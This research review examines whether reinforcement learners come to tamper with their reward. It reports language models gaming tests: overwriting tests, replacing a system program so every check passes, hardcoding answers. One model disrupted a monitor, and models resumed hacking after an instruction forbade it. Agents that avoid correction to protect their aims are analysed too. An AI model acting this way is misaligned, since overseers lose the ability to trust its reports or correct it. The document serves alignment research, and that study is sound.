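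An update that makes $a$ more probable also makes $b$ more probable if the two directions largely agree, and less probable if they oppose each other. If the two actions depend on entirely separate weights, the probability of $b$ doesn't change. In a table, entries for different states share no weights, which is why a tabular learner has to try tampering before it can learn to do it.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula of this kind for language models and illustrated it with a small network that reads handwritten digits. An update on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the answer "4" for other images of 4s and for images of 9s, which look similar. The network's answers for digits that look very different from a 4 hardly changed. By the same reasoning, training a language model on one answer slightly raises the probability of similar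 answers.

Large language models compute somewhat similar internal features for almost any two pieces of text. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) measured this similarity in two models, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing the same way, and found averages of 0.61 and 0.66. Similarity this general does not imply that rewarding any answer would make tampering more probable. Tomihari proved that when all features point in broadly similar directions, the part of the update that depends on them mainly raises the probability of the word the model has just produced, whatever the context, which makes the model more confident and its output less varied. A link between one particular kind of act and another has to come from the rest of the gradient, which reflects how the network computes its features.

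### Light switches and the reward button

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the robot also has to turn on the lights, and decides whether to press each switch it meets. Three features describe a switch: whether it can be pressed, whether it controls a light, and whether it delivers reward. A light switch has features (1, 1, 0) and the reward button has (1, 0, 1). The probability of a press is $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $x$ is the list of features, $w$ is a list of three weights and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The weights start at (0, 0, −4), so the robot presses a light switch with probability 0.5 and the reward button with probability 0.018.

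Training on light switches alone then raises or lowers the first two weights by 3:

| Training on light switches | Final weights | Pressing a light switch | Pressing the reward button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, −4) | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| Rewarded | (3, 3, −4) | 0.998 | 0.27 |
| Rewarded, but the button lacks the first feature | (3, 3, −4) | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| Punished | (−3, −3, −4) | 0.002 | 0.001 |

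In the second row, the robot is 15 times as likely to tamper as it was, although it has never touched the button, because it has learned to press things. Nothing in the example involves the robot wanting reward or knowing what the button does.

The probability of pressing the button rises quickly at first and then more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 for each light switch and no baseline, about 42 rewarded presses of light switches raise it from 0.018 to 0.047, and about 2,000 raise it to 0.27. Once the robot presses light switches almost every time, each further press has a very small gradient and so has little effect on anything else. A robot that keeps meeting tasks it hasn't mastered would keep receiving large updates, and any feature those tasks share with tampering would keep growing.

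The effect matters even if tampering is initially far less likely. Suppose its probability is one in a million, as in the earlier calculation, which gave about a 10% chance of at least one act of tampering in 100,000 episodes. The same training on light switches would raise the probability to about 20 in a million, and the chance of at least one act in the next 100,000 episodes to about 87%. One such act could then be enough to make tampering the robot's usual choice. If the robot were instead punished for pressing light switches, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. Turner's calculation may therefore be correct for a fixed starting probability, but training on other acts changes that probability, so the calculation may greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

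### What punishment does to everything else

Actions available in the same situation affect one another even if they share no features, because their probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose an agent with a softmax policy tidies 90% of the time, idles 8%, tips out the bin and refills it 1.9%, and presses the reward button 0.1%. The person catches it refilling the bin and gives it a reward of −1. With a learning rate of 1, this single update cuts refilling to 0.3% and pressing the button to about 0.04%, while tidying rises to about 96%.

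Punishing one output pushes probability towards whichever other output was already the most likely, and usually away from the unlikely ones. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They found it strongest when training punishes outputs that the model would hardly ever have produced. Reinforcement learning mostly punishes outputs the learner has just produced, which tend to be more probable, so the effect should be milder there. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that negative updates also occur in GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models, so the effect still arises in reinforcement learning.

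Squeezing helps when tampering is rare. It would do harm if tampering had already become the robot's most likely choice in some situation, because punishing any alternative there would make tampering even more likely.

### Changes with no particular direction

In value-based methods, the corresponding formula uses the gradients of the estimated values, and the size of the update depends on how wrong the old estimate was. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on Atari games. A single update, based on 32 recorded steps, changed the top-rated action in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50 researchers in the field how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

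Over a full training run of ten million updates, the agent's top-rated action in each state changed a million times on average. Much of this change was unrelated to improvement. Agents that already played Pong about as well as possible still changed their top-rated action in about 5% of states at each update. Training only a linear function instead of a deep network made the changes far smaller.

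This matters for estimates of how often a learner will tamper by accident. Earlier, the chance that a robot would press its button depended on ε, its rate of deliberate random actions. Schaul and colleagues set ε to zero after the first 2% of training, and in many of the games the agent still learned well, because the action it rated highest kept changing and so it tried different things. When they also had the agent act on a copy of the network that they updated only occasionally, performance collapsed in most games. So a designer who turns off random actions to keep a value-based robot away from the button has not stopped it from exploring. However, the changes don't favour the button in particular, and Schaul and colleagues think they probably favour actions that the network already rates almost as highly as the best one.

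### Joining fragments of separate episodes

Value-based methods can also combine experiences that never occurred together. Suppose an engineer once placed the robot in a storeroom with a reward button, and the robot pressed it and received 10. In a separate episode, the robot started in the kitchen, went through the hallway into the storeroom while cleaning, left the button alone, and earned nothing.

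Q-learning links the two episodes through the storeroom. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the value of pressing the button is 10, the value of entering the storeroom from the hallway is 9, and the value of going from the kitchen into the hallway is 8.1. If binning a can in the kitchen earns a reward of 1, the robot will now leave the cans and head for the button, although it has never made that trip and pressed the button in the same episode.

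REINFORCE would not make this connection from the same record, because the cleaning trip earned no reward. The robot would be more likely to press the button if it were in the storeroom, but it would not have learned to go there.

Researchers call this stitching, which *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as combining parts of different trajectories into trajectories that the data did not contain. Stitching weakens the argument that the button is safe because tampering takes a long sequence of moves. If tampering takes ten moves, the robot can learn it without making all ten correctly in a single attempt, as long as each move appears somewhere in the record and the last one earned reward.

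A learner that stores its values in a table can link the two episodes only if they pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that this rarely happens outside small problems. Paths cross less often when the state has more dimensions. A network can only link episodes through states that it treats as similar. If the robot pressed the button at night and went on its cleaning trip by day, the link depends on whether its network gives the dark storeroom and the bright one similar values.

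Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. In the first test, the agent learned to move boxes from one quarter of the board to the next, then had to move them to the quarter diagonally opposite. In the second, some boxes were already in place during training, and the agent then had to move all of them. They compared methods like Q-learning, which update each estimate using the next one, with Monte Carlo methods, which learn only from complete returns. The Monte Carlo methods could also combine fragments of different training episodes, and in the second test they often did about as well as the methods like Q-learning. In the first test, performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew, and even the methods like Q-learning could fail. A larger network helped more than the choice of method.

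So the contrast with REINFORCE is less sharp for large networks than in the storeroom example. But in both cases, the learner puts together a route to something it has already found rewarding. If no record contains a rewarded press, there is no value to propagate from the storeroom back to the hallway.

### Overrated actions

A network can also mistakenly give an untried action a high value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They trained pairs of agents to control a simulated one-legged robot, using the same algorithm and data for both agents in a pair. Only one agent chose the actions that produced the data, and the other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps recorded by an expert. It soon preferred actions the expert had never taken,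 and its value estimates grew without limit.

The network's value estimates for untried actions can be too high or too low, but choosing the maximum favors those that are too high. Suppose 20 untried actions are all worth nothing, and the network's estimates for them are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.9 on average, and the learner will pick that action. Q-learning then carries this overestimate back to earlier steps, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

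If pressing the reward button is one of these 20 actions, it has a one in 20 chance of getting the highest estimate, the same as opening a window. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that a learner which can try an overrated action will collect data about it and correct the estimate. As with optimistic starting values, the robot would soon stop opening the window but keep pressing the button, so random errors can lead to lasting tampering only if the robot actually presses the button. A robot that learns solely from old records never makes this correction, and might choose the button or the window only because it overestimated that action's value.

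Extrapolation error also follows some regular patterns. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows that common networks tend to extend the trend at the edge of their data in a straight line. In four sets of recorded robot movements, the average action was between 62% and 84% of the maximum size, while the actions that the trained network rated highest averaged between 95% and 99%. This bias favours extreme movements regardless of the reward they actually earn. It would favour tampering only if tampering happened to involve an extreme movement, for instance if the robot could set off its button by slamming an arm down on the table.

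Collecting new data reduces these errors but does not remove them. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk. The agent's estimates were considerably worse for unrecorded actions that its current policy would choose in recorded states than for recorded actions held back from training. The more updates the agent made for each new observation, the more it overestimated.

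A network can sometimes correctly judge an action it has never seen anyone take. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) describes a test with ten actions, each with five visible features. An action's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner does not know the weights. The record contains only seven of the actions. The best actions are among the other three, and a learner can work this out because seven actions are generally enough to estimate five weights.

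For tampering, this kind of inference is likely to have the opposite effect. A robot that has learned from thousands of cans that it gets reward when trash lands in the bin would correctly predict no reward for most acts that leave the trash on the floor. Pressing the button also leaves it there, so the robot would rate that act as worthless. Tampering yields reward because it breaks the usual relationship between acts and reward, and a network that has learned only that relationship has no basis for predicting the reward from tampering. It would need features that describe how the reward is produced, such as whether someone has pressed the button.

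### Wrong answers that spread between prompts

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measures most directly how updates spread. The researchers trained a very small language model, with about 100,000 weights, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Every answer was a two-digit string, so there were only 100 possible answers and they could calculate the probability of each one exactly. For each problem, a checking program accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong one. Giving that wrong answer is specification gaming in the terms used here, because the checking program works as written.

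Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. The total number of errors in the checking program stayed the same. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong ones. Training then had these effects, averaged over ten runs:

| Wrong answer the program accepts | Accepted answers that are wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
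| Different for every problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same for all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

They explain the difference with a version of the gradient formula. When the model gives a wrong answer on a problem that accepts it, the update makes that answer more probable on other problems as well. When it gives the answer on a problem that rejects it, the result is below the baseline, and the update makes the answer less probable everywhere. Suppose the model earns reward on a fraction $V$ of its attempts, the wrong answer is equally probable on all problems, and a fraction $u$ of them accept it. Each accepting problem pushes with strength $1-V$ and each rejecting one with strength $-V$, so the combined push is proportional to

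$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V \;=\; u-V$$

If $V$ is 0.5, an answer accepted on 25% of the problems becomes less common, and one accepted on 75% becomes more common. Once $V$ reaches 0.9, even an answer accepted on 80% of the problems becomes less common.

To check that shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, starting from identical weights. Each doubling of the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then raised the share of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the shared network. The 0.2-point change was too small to distinguish from zero.

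There is stronger evidence that training suppresses narrow wrong answers than that it increases universal ones. At the learning rate in the table, in the ten runs with a universal wrong answer, its share ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting level. At three times that learning rate, its share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, while narrow wrong answers still declined. At the highest learning rates, narrow wrong answers increased too. The simple formula is also only a rough guide, because for individual problems it predicted the direction of the push from other problems little better than chance.

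The study is about answers that the model could already give because the researchers had trained it to give them earlier. In the main experiment, each update used all 100 possible answers, so none went unsampled. The study therefore shows that reward on one problem changes behaviour on another through shared weights, but it doesn't show a model acquiring something it had never done. A form of tampering that works on every task, such as editing the file that contains the tests, would resemble the universal wrong answer. Once the model had started to do it, reward on every task would reinforce it. Tampering that works on only one task would tend to die out.

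### Which kinds of inexperience are enough

"Never experienced" has four meanings, but people usually mean that the learner never sampled the act. Training can still make such an act more probable if the learner is a network. Training on the light switches raised the probability of pressing the button from 0.018 to 0.27, although the learner never pressed it. However, the learner cannot find out from its own rewards that an act it never sampled would be rewarded. In all of these examples, an act that appears in no record becomes more probable because it resembles something else or because of a random error, and the size of the reward it would have brought has no effect.

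If the learner has also never sampled anything similar to tampering, reward can't raise the probability of tampering in this way. But similarity has to be defined by the network's gradients. A robot that has never seen a switch may still have learned to reach for small objects on tables, and pressing the button could share that feature. With a value-based method, random errors in the value estimates might send the robot to the button even if it has sampled nothing similar.

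Descriptions of tampering that a learner saw in pretraining matter, although the formula has no term for them, because pretraining sets the weights from which reinforcement learning starts. Those weights determine how probable tampering is at first and which acts it shares features with. A robot trained from scratch on camera images might connect its reward button with light switches because both are small and white. A language model that has read about people cheating on tests and stealing answer keys might instead connect those two acts.

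A learner may also tamper but receive no reward for it, like the robot that pressed an unplugged button. If that outcome falls below the learner's baseline, the update directly makes tampering less likely. In the light-switch example, the gradient for pressing the reward button has an inner product of about 1.93 with itself at the start of training, and 0.49 with the gradient for pressing a light switch. One press of the reward button with an advantage of −1 would therefore cancel the effect of about four rewarded presses of a light switch, though enough rewarded presses of other switches could still outweigh it.

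Mathematically, tampering can thus become more probable without being sampled, but how much this happens in a real system depends on inner products between gradients, which none of these studies measured for tampering. Researchers could measure them without letting a model tamper. They could write an example of tampering themselves, compute the gradient that would make the model more likely to produce it, and compare this with the gradients from the model's ordinary rewarded work. They would have to repeat the comparison during training, because the features that two acts share can change along with the weights.

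## Whether a learner that foresees tampering would choose it

If the robot can predict what would happen if it pressed its own reward button, whether it presses the button depends on how it scores plans. Suppose it expects ten presses from its supervisor if it spends the next hour binning cans, and 1,000 presses if it stands at the table and presses the button itself while the cans stay on the floor. It will tamper if it scores plans by the number of presses, but not if it scores them by the number of cans in the bin, because tampering would then score zero however accurately the robot predicts the reward.

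Turner and the critics disagree about which kind of scoring will result from training. Designers can also build a scoring rule into an agent, which is the easiest case to analyse.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues call one such rule current-reward-function optimization. They trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that step, such as whether it rewards rocks or diamonds. At step $k$, an ordinary reward-maximizing agent chooses the plan with the highest value of the first sum below, and a current-reward-function agent the plan with the highest value of the second:

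$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $m$ is the last step. In the second sum, the agent judges every future state by the reward function it has now, which its later actions can't change. If the agent flips the rock switch before the rock arrives in the goal area at step 20 of a 100-step episode, the rock adds about 80 to the first sum but still subtracts about 80 from the second. An agent that maximizes the second sum therefore gains nothing by flipping the switch.

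The agent's aims still change if something else changes the function, so it might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out again. Its plans depend on whether it takes such changes into account. In the world of rocks and diamonds, the function at first rewards rocks, and visiting the user corrects it. An agent that foresees its own change of aim avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always follow its present function has no reason to avoid the user, so it crosses the user's tile and then collects diamonds. The first agent never touches the switches, but it evades correction, which also counts as tampering on Everitt and colleagues' definition.

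Their results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The rule also doesn't protect the function's inputs. In another version of the grid world, the agent sees only four cells and can add fake diamonds to its view. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view will count the fakes too, so the agent can gain reward without changing the function.

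The agent must also be able to calculate what reward its current reward function would give in a situation it has only imagined. This is easy when tiles on the floor specify the rule. If a person gives the reward by pressing a button, the designer would first need a program that predicts that person's judgement.

### One estimate for rocks and one for diamonds

DeepMind's agent with separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds used a model-free version of this rule and did not learn to move the reward word. Pushing the word makes rocks earn reward, so a standard learner, which has a single estimate for all future reward, raises its estimate for that action. The DeepMind agent's diamond estimate for pushing the word does not rise.

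How strongly the agent avoids the word could depend on its learning algorithm. Suppose that after pushing the word it could still collect diamonds worth 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning assumes the agent will next take the best action for collecting diamonds, so it values the push at 4.5, the same as any other wasted move. SARSA instead uses the action the agent actually takes next. After a push the agent goes for rocks, so the estimated diamond value of pushing falls towards zero, and the agent learns to avoid the word. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA take changes of aim into account, while Q-learning ignores them. A model-free learner could thus come to avoid having its aims changed, but in this example it learns to do so from pushes it has already made.

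Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that either kind of agent could still push the word by accident. If an agent moves at random 10% of the time and one of four possible moves would push the word, the chance is 2.5% for each step it spends next to the word, or about 40% over 20 such steps. After the accident, the agent maximizes the rock estimate. The rule that kept it from tampering then gives it no reason to move the word back, because doing so would add no rocks.

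### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner argues that a learner could come to protect its aims even if no one designed it to. Suppose the agent in the raspberry example, which has never reached the blueberry worth 100 at the end of the maze, now understands its own training. It predicts that if it reached the blueberry, the update would make it seek blueberries, and it would collect fewer raspberries. Because it wants raspberries, it stays out of the maze. Its training data therefore never include a blueberry, so no update makes it seek one.

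Whether the agent would choose to tamper depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the agent plans ten days ahead, and each day it can collect either 10 raspberries or one blueberry. If it enters the maze on the first day, it will seek only blueberries from then on.

| How the agent scores plans | Stay out | Enter the maze | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By predicted reward | 100 | 1,000 | Enter |
| By raspberries, foreseeing its own change | 100 | 0 | Stay out |
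| By raspberries, ignoring its own change | 100 | 90 | Stay out |

The agent in the last row stays out only because it would lose a day of picking by making the trip. If raspberries grew along the path through the maze, it would have no reason to avoid the blueberry, and its wants could change without it having tried to prevent that. The agent in the second row would still stay out. It would also avoid correction, just as the rock-collecting agent avoids the user to keep collecting rocks. Byrnes, who defended this part of Turner's argument, was glad that agents might permanently avoid tampering but very unhappy that they might lock in their aims before those aims were what the designers wanted.

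Another participant in the discussion noted that a different line of theory predicts the opposite, that an agent that wants raspberries should take the blueberry to protect its wish for raspberries. The two predictions differ in what they assume an update strengthens. If it strengthens the wish for whatever the agent just obtained, eating the blueberry endangers the agent's aims. But if the agent ate the blueberry as a means to getting raspberries later, and the update strengthens that whole line of reasoning, the wish for raspberries survives.

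Byrnes associated the first case with model-based agents that learn continuously, and the second with model-free learning that updates at the end of each episode. This is a problem for Turner's original claim, which was about model-free policy-gradient methods. With those methods, a policy that foresees its updates might maximize reward during training, by tampering if necessary, even though its ultimate goal is something else.

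### Whether predicting the update means wanting the reward

The most direct reply to Turner came from a commenter who called the raspberry agent a bizarre combination. The commenter argued that if the agent can predict how an update will change it, it can also predict the larger reward, and any sensible planner would then take the blueberry unless it had some other reason not to. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would take it.

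Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, which reached an average of 194% of human performance on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It searches through possible sequences of moves and scores each one as

$$\text{score}=\hat r_1+\gamma\,\hat r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}\,\hat r_k+\gamma^{k}\,V$$

Here $\hat r_1$ to $\hat r_k$ are the rewards that the model predicts for the next $k$ steps, and $V$ is a learned estimate of the reward after that. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the search looks five steps ahead. If the blueberry is the third step's reward and the model predicts it correctly, it adds about 98 to the score, and EfficientZero will pursue it. If the blueberry is 50 steps away, it can affect the score only through $V$, which the algorithm learned from experience that included no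 blueberries.

The predicted rewards also come from a network trained on recorded experience. If EfficientZero had never reached a blueberry, it would have no data showing that blueberries are worth 100. During training, EfficientZero adds noise to its search so that it tries different moves, and in a short maze it would probably reach the blueberry by chance. The commenter might well win the bet, but the agent would have learned about the reward by trying it.

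EfficientZero also doesn't fully test Turner's example. Its model predicts the game and doesn't need to predict how training will change EfficientZero's own networks, so EfficientZero would have no reason to protect its present aims. The commenter argued that if an agent avoided updates in this way, EfficientZero could not work at all, since every better plan it finds is like the blueberry in Turner's example. But a raspberry-seeker could accept updates that make it better at finding raspberries and avoid only those that would make it seek something else.

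Turner replied that people noticed that vices reinforce themselves long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry. Someone who has watched friends take up gambling can predict that one evening at the casino would make another more likely, and still not want to go. Turner expected an agent to care about reward somewhat, as a secondary value, and was unsure when it would start to avoid updates that reinforce behavior in this way.

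### What the learned values add

Another participant suggested how an agent could predict reward without pursuing it. The agent's model predicts what will happen, but a learned value function determines which outcomes it prefers, and this function may not match the reward. Planners need such a function because they can rarely calculate every consequence. A chess program, for example, has to identify promising positions long before it can calculate a checkmate.

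*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes this as a planner inside a larger system. The planner acts on its present desires, while a separate process keeps adjusting them to match the reward. The whole system maximizes reward even though the planner itself does not. Byrnes adds that designers should not want a perfect match. The desires start out random, so training has to move them towards the reward, but desires that matched it exactly would favour tampering.

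How much the learned values matter depends on how far ahead the agent searches. If every step brings the same reward and the discount factor is 0.99, predicted rewards from a five-step search make up about 5% of a plan's total value, and the learned estimate supplies the other 95%. With a 500-step search, predicted rewards make up more than 99%. Turner accepts that an agent which relies mainly on an explicit search for reward will pursue reward, but doesn't expect the same of game-playing systems that rely heavily on learned evaluations.

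The defender of EfficientZero answered that planning also trains the learned values, so the two should converge. In EfficientZero, the policy network learns to imitate the search's choices. If the search correctly predicts that the blueberry brings 100, training can make the network favour that route before the agent has taken it. The defender also argued that the possibility of a mismatch between values and reward is not evidence that mismatches are common.

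When a model-free learner's network plans internally, no one has specified how it scores plans. The Sokoban network seems to ignore the reward penalty for each step when it judges routes, which is some evidence that learned planners can score plans by something other than reward. But this network had nothing to gain by tampering, so it never had to choose whether to tamper.

### People who decline drugs

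Turner's main evidence that real learners avoid rewards they foresee is that most people know some drugs cause intense pleasure and still don't take them. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is sure that it would cause very strong feelings, yet finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral. Byrnes argues that the brain adjusts its desires strongly in response to pleasure it has felt, but only weakly in response to descriptions, so people can become addicted by taking cocaine but not by reading about it. Everitt and colleagues mention a classic experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure center of their brains and soon forgot to eat and sleep, but these rats had felt the stimulation rather than only foreseen it.

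The comparison supports the claim that an agent can know about a reward without pursuing it. But declining a drug doesn't show that someone is indifferent to reward. Addiction can bring illness, poverty and years of misery, so a person who cared only about lifetime pleasure might decline too. A better test would be a drug whose only bad effect was to replace the person's other interests.

Some people also seek out drugs because they have heard how good drugs feel, and many more care about pleasure to some degree. Turner believes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Turner concludes that reward is probably a secondary motive for most people and a primary one for a few, and that we therefore can't rule out AI systems that care strongly about reward.

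Christiano doubts that people are a good guide to how artificial learners would behave. Human brains do not seem to be pure reinforcement learners, and much else in them may shape what people want. For example, the details of people's fear of death and their wish for their children to succeed don't seem to fit the theory that all desires are learned from an inborn reward. If so, people may turn down drugs because of something that an artificial learner lacks.

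Byrnes objected that any model-based reinforcement learner also has code that doesn't learn from reward, yet is still a reinforcement learner. This is a fair point about terminology, but it doesn't remove Christiano's doubt. Over many generations, people evolved fears and attachments that keep them from chasing pleasure at any cost, while a robot trained from random weights has only what it acquired in its own training.

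### A learner that screens its own experience

In a June 2026 experiment, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski gave artificial learners something like the raspberry agent's foresight. Their paper, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adds a check to two value-based methods. When the learner receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, it makes two copies of itself. One copy trains for a while on the existing data, and the other on the same data plus the new experience. The learner then uses its current reward model and value estimates to score how each copy would behave. It keeps the new experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

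The researchers tested this in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raised the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. In one robot task, a hidden button gave a single bonus of 50 if an arm stayed in a small region for 15 frames. The ordinary learners exploited these rewards, while the screened learners largely avoided them and ended up performing about as well as learners trained on the true reward. Unlike Turner's agent, the screened learners sampled the misleading rewards, but discarded those records and restarted the episode.

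The check worked only if the learners looked far enough ahead. It became unreliable when the researchers instead compared the policy before and after a single update, because behaviour changed only once the value estimates had begun to favour the new reward. By then, the learner was evaluating the change with estimates that already favoured it.

The check also needed accurate values and accurate predictions. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each score is within ε of the true return, the check rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. With scores accurate to within 3 points, it could still admit an experience that lowers the true return by up to 6 points. In the tomato-watering world, the check worked only when the researchers gave the learner a model that showed the real state of the tomatoes, because otherwise the bucket distorted the learner's forecasts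 as well.

This is the best evidence here that judging changes by present values can keep a learner from coming to prefer tampering. However, the researchers designed the check and added it to the learner from outside. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such foresight, or that a network would use it to protect its aims.

### What would defeat avoidance

Foresight protects only aims that the learner already has. In the simplest of the grid worlds, where the agent should push a box upwards, Opryshko and colleagues varied how long the agent first trained in a version without the misleading reward. The check gave no protection to agents that skipped this training. Some runs avoided the misleading reward after only 100 steps of this training, and all did after 300, though most had not yet learned the best policy. A robot that finds its button before it has learned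 to care about tidying would likewise have little reason to refuse the reward.

The learner's current values may also favour the wrong thing. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to keep collecting boosts instead of following the course. If a learner's reward model already counts boosts as valuable, their check will allow it to collect more. A policy may likewise already seek reward because ordinary work taught it to guess what its raters would prefer. If it foresees that tampering would bring more reward, its present aims give it a reason to tamper, and it would favour an update that strengthened those aims.

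Designers can also force a learner to explore. Turner agrees that an agent forced to tamper would become a tamperer. An ε-greedy learner always has some chance of taking any available action, so if it stands next to its button, it will eventually press it. But an agent that foresees this can stay away from the table. If tampering takes ten moves, the agent can turn back after each random step toward it, so random actions alone may never complete the sequence. Avoidance is harder for an off-policy learner, because its training data may include a recording of another robot being rewarded for pressing the button, even if the learner never goes near the table.

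## What experiments on language models show

The small agents that learned to tamper between 2017 and 2020 were not trained on text, but a language model has probably been trained on descriptions of tampering, so it may have learned about the act without ever performing it. If it then tampers on a new task, the cause could be the rewards it received, the text it was trained on, or both, and most experiments cannot separate these.

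It is also hard to establish what a language model has experienced. Companies keep the details of how they train their leading models private, so outsiders cannot check whether a model sampled tampering during reinforcement learning. Even a small amount of tampering in the training data can matter. *Countdown-Code* is a test environment where a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or manipulate the program that checks its answer. Models learned to manipulate the program when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained such behaviour.

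Language model researchers usually use "reward hacking", or just "hacking", for both tampering and specification gaming, so we need to check which of the two a result involves before using it as evidence about tampering.

### Two models trained on tasks they could cheat

In 2026 Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks with exploitable scoring. They took some tasks from existing collections of software problems and built others to reward as many kinds of hacking as possible. Earlier studies had usually offered one to three tricks that worked on every problem. The new tasks required a wider range of tricks, some of which the model could use only by paying attention to the particular task.

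Yudelson and Ivanov used only reinforcement learning and never told the models that the tricks existed, though they presented the tasks in an order that encouraged exploration. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily, so the one-in-a-million starting probability used earlier to illustrate Turner's argument is far too low for models like these.

GPT-OSS most often overwrote the tests, or read the expected answers and returned them. Kimi most often wrote the expected answers directly into its program. Overwriting a test is tampering because the test is part of the process that produces the reward, whereas returning a known answer is specification gaming because the test still works as written. In one environment, GPT-OSS could not overwrite the tests, and the researchers expected that it would have to reason about each problem. Instead, it learned to replace a system program that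 the tests relied on, so that every run reported success. This form of tampering worked on any problem in that environment.

In most of its hacking attempts, GPT-OSS first considered how to solve the problem, then wrote that it could cheat, and then thought at length about how. Sometimes it tried an honest solution first and failed. The researchers never saw Kimi write that it was going to cheat, even when it took several steps to access the contents of the test files.

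GPT-OSS had therefore sampled tampering many times by the end of training. The study held out whole environments but not tampering itself, so it tests whether hacking carries over to unfamiliar settings. That is easier than learning to tamper from gaming alone.

### Where the hacking carried over

On several held-out tests, the trained models attempted hacks much more often than the original models and succeeded more often. One test was a chess game against a strong program. Another was School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks introduced in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* that includes writing poetry and simple programming. Hacking increased on the tasks that didn't involve programming, so the models had learned something broader than a few ways to defeat software tests.

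The models also found hacks that nobody had planned. In one held-out environment, a model had to speed up a long computation, and the researchers expected it to use more processors than it was allowed. The model hacked this environment more and more as training on the other tasks went on, but mainly by doing the calculations before the timed part began and reusing the results. This is specification gaming, because the clock worked as intended and the model did not interfere with it.

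Other results were much weaker. The researchers expected the trained models to succeed every time in some environments, including one that closely resembled part of the training, but the models seemed unable to find the hack. In a maze environment, a model could have discovered a flaw in the reward function by searching the file system for the file that contained it. Models usually didn't search very hard, but on the few occasions when they found the file, they exploited the flaw. In the transcripts, models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, or misunderstood what would earn reward.

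Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and at most a weak drive to use them. A general drive to obtain reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever reward was available, but the gains were very uneven. They add that the models did not acquire such a drive even though training would have rewarded it well. This counts against the strongest version of Christiano's argument, in which rewarding a motive is enough to produce it eventually.

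The uneven results could reflect a weak motive to seek reward, too little exploration, or both. In an environment based on guessing numbers, both models took the most highly rewarded action once they had found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. A slight penalty on long responses during training may have discouraged exploration. The paper acknowledges that training may also have been too short or too narrow, since nearly all the tasks involved software. Kimi was harder to train than GPT-OSS, and on one collection of software problems it never found any hacks.

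Hacking did not make the models misbehave in other ways. Both models scored close to zero on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor. This was true both before and after training. The researchers then tried to provoke a wider change by adding an instruction partway through training that called hacking unacceptable and forbade it. The models briefly hacked less, but reward brought them back to their earlier rate, and they never mentioned the instruction. Their behaviour elsewhere still hardly changed.

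### When a model needs to be told

Yudelson and Ivanov write that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to discover hacks during reinforcement learning without first telling the models about them, through extra training documents or in the prompt. If so, this is the exploration problem that Turner described, in a large pretrained model whose general pretraining did not make a first hack likely enough without a specific description.

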